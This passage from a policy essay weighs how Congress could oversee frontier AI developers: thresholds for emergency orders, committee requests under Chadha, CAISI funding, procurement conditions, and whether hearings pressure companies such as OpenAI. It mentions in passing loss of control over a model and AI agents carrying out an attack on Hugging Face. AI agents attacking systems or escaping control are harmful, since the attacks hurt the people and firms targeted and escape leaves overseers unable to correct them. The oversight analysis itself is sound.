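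The threshold for an order is also much higher than the threshold for a report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government would see a lot but could "only act on large events". A developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, but an order would require a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The known harm from the attack on Hugging Face was far smaller. Since the bill's test is future risk, the Secretary could still have argued that agents capable of the attack might cause a disaster next time, but a Secretary who preferred not to act could easily have argued the opposite.

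Congress can't give a committee the power to issue the order, but it could give a named committee the right to request one and to receive the Secretary's decision, with written reasons, within, say, 72 hours. The bill already lets a developer apply to have an order lifted and requires a decision within 14 days. *Chadha* would not prevent Congress from giving the committee this right, because the Secretary would still make the decision. A Secretary who had to sign a refusal would know that the committee could publish it if the model later caused harm.

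### CAISI's money

Funding for CAISI would give Congress little leverage over developers, because they voluntarily let the center test their models. Cutting the center's budget would mean developers faced fewer tests. The draft Great American AI Act's proposed $100 million a year is also small compared with what the companies spend. It is about 3 percent of the minimum average annual AI spending at which a developer would need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act.

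More money for CAISI could help indirectly. Developers have reasons to want a respected government test, which can reassure customers and draw on classified knowledge of weapons that no private evaluator has. A well-staffed CAISI might therefore get earlier and deeper access. Congress could also make CAISI's funding conditional on sharing its results with a named committee. Developers might accept that if they could get such a test nowhere else, but otherwise some would probably stop cooperating.

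Congress has more leverage through government purchasing. It could forbid agencies to buy models from a developer that had not reported its incidents or allowed an independent evaluation. This would matter most to companies that sell to the Pentagon and least to those that do little federal business. But if the company with the best model for finding software flaws refused the terms, agencies could not buy that model.

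### Theatre or pressure

Critics of congressional investigations say oversight is only for show if a committee has no power to halt anything. Mother Jones described Hawley's investigation of OpenAI as "more like a mild concession" to public anger than a path to regulation, and noted that most AI bills had not received a committee vote. A developer can apologize at a hearing, promise to do better, and still release its next model on schedule. The hearing may also help the company by making voters think someone is overseeing it.

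The opposing view is that exposure changes how companies behave, even when no one can give them orders. On 9 September, the date of Hawley's letter, OpenAI said it wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements. Its conduct in Australia is better evidence, since a company can ask for regulation and still lobby over the details. After its long delay in reporting the Medicare breach, the company said it had reported another breach within two days, the week before its executive testified.

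It is hard to say how much of this the legislators achieved. OpenAI was also facing regulators, journalists and worried customers, and outsiders had uncovered most of the damaging facts before any committee did. But a company that expects questions under oath has a reason to fix problems beforehand, which nobody outside the company would see. The Backpage case supports both views, since the company reacted within hours but its advertisers moved to another page.

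The critics are right that a committee is too slow to stop a release by itself, but that doesn't mean it should have the power to stop one, even if the Constitution allowed it. Members who take an industry's money, or whose states host its data centers, might halt a rival's model for bad reasons or protect a dangerous one. It would be safer to give an agency the power to stop a model and let a committee expose any failure to use that power.

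Public exposure can also make companies more secretive. If every frank report led to a televised hearing, developers would have a reason to investigate less. A committee could reduce that risk by holding its first session on a self-reported incident in private and keeping public hearings for companies that hid a problem or failed to fix it.
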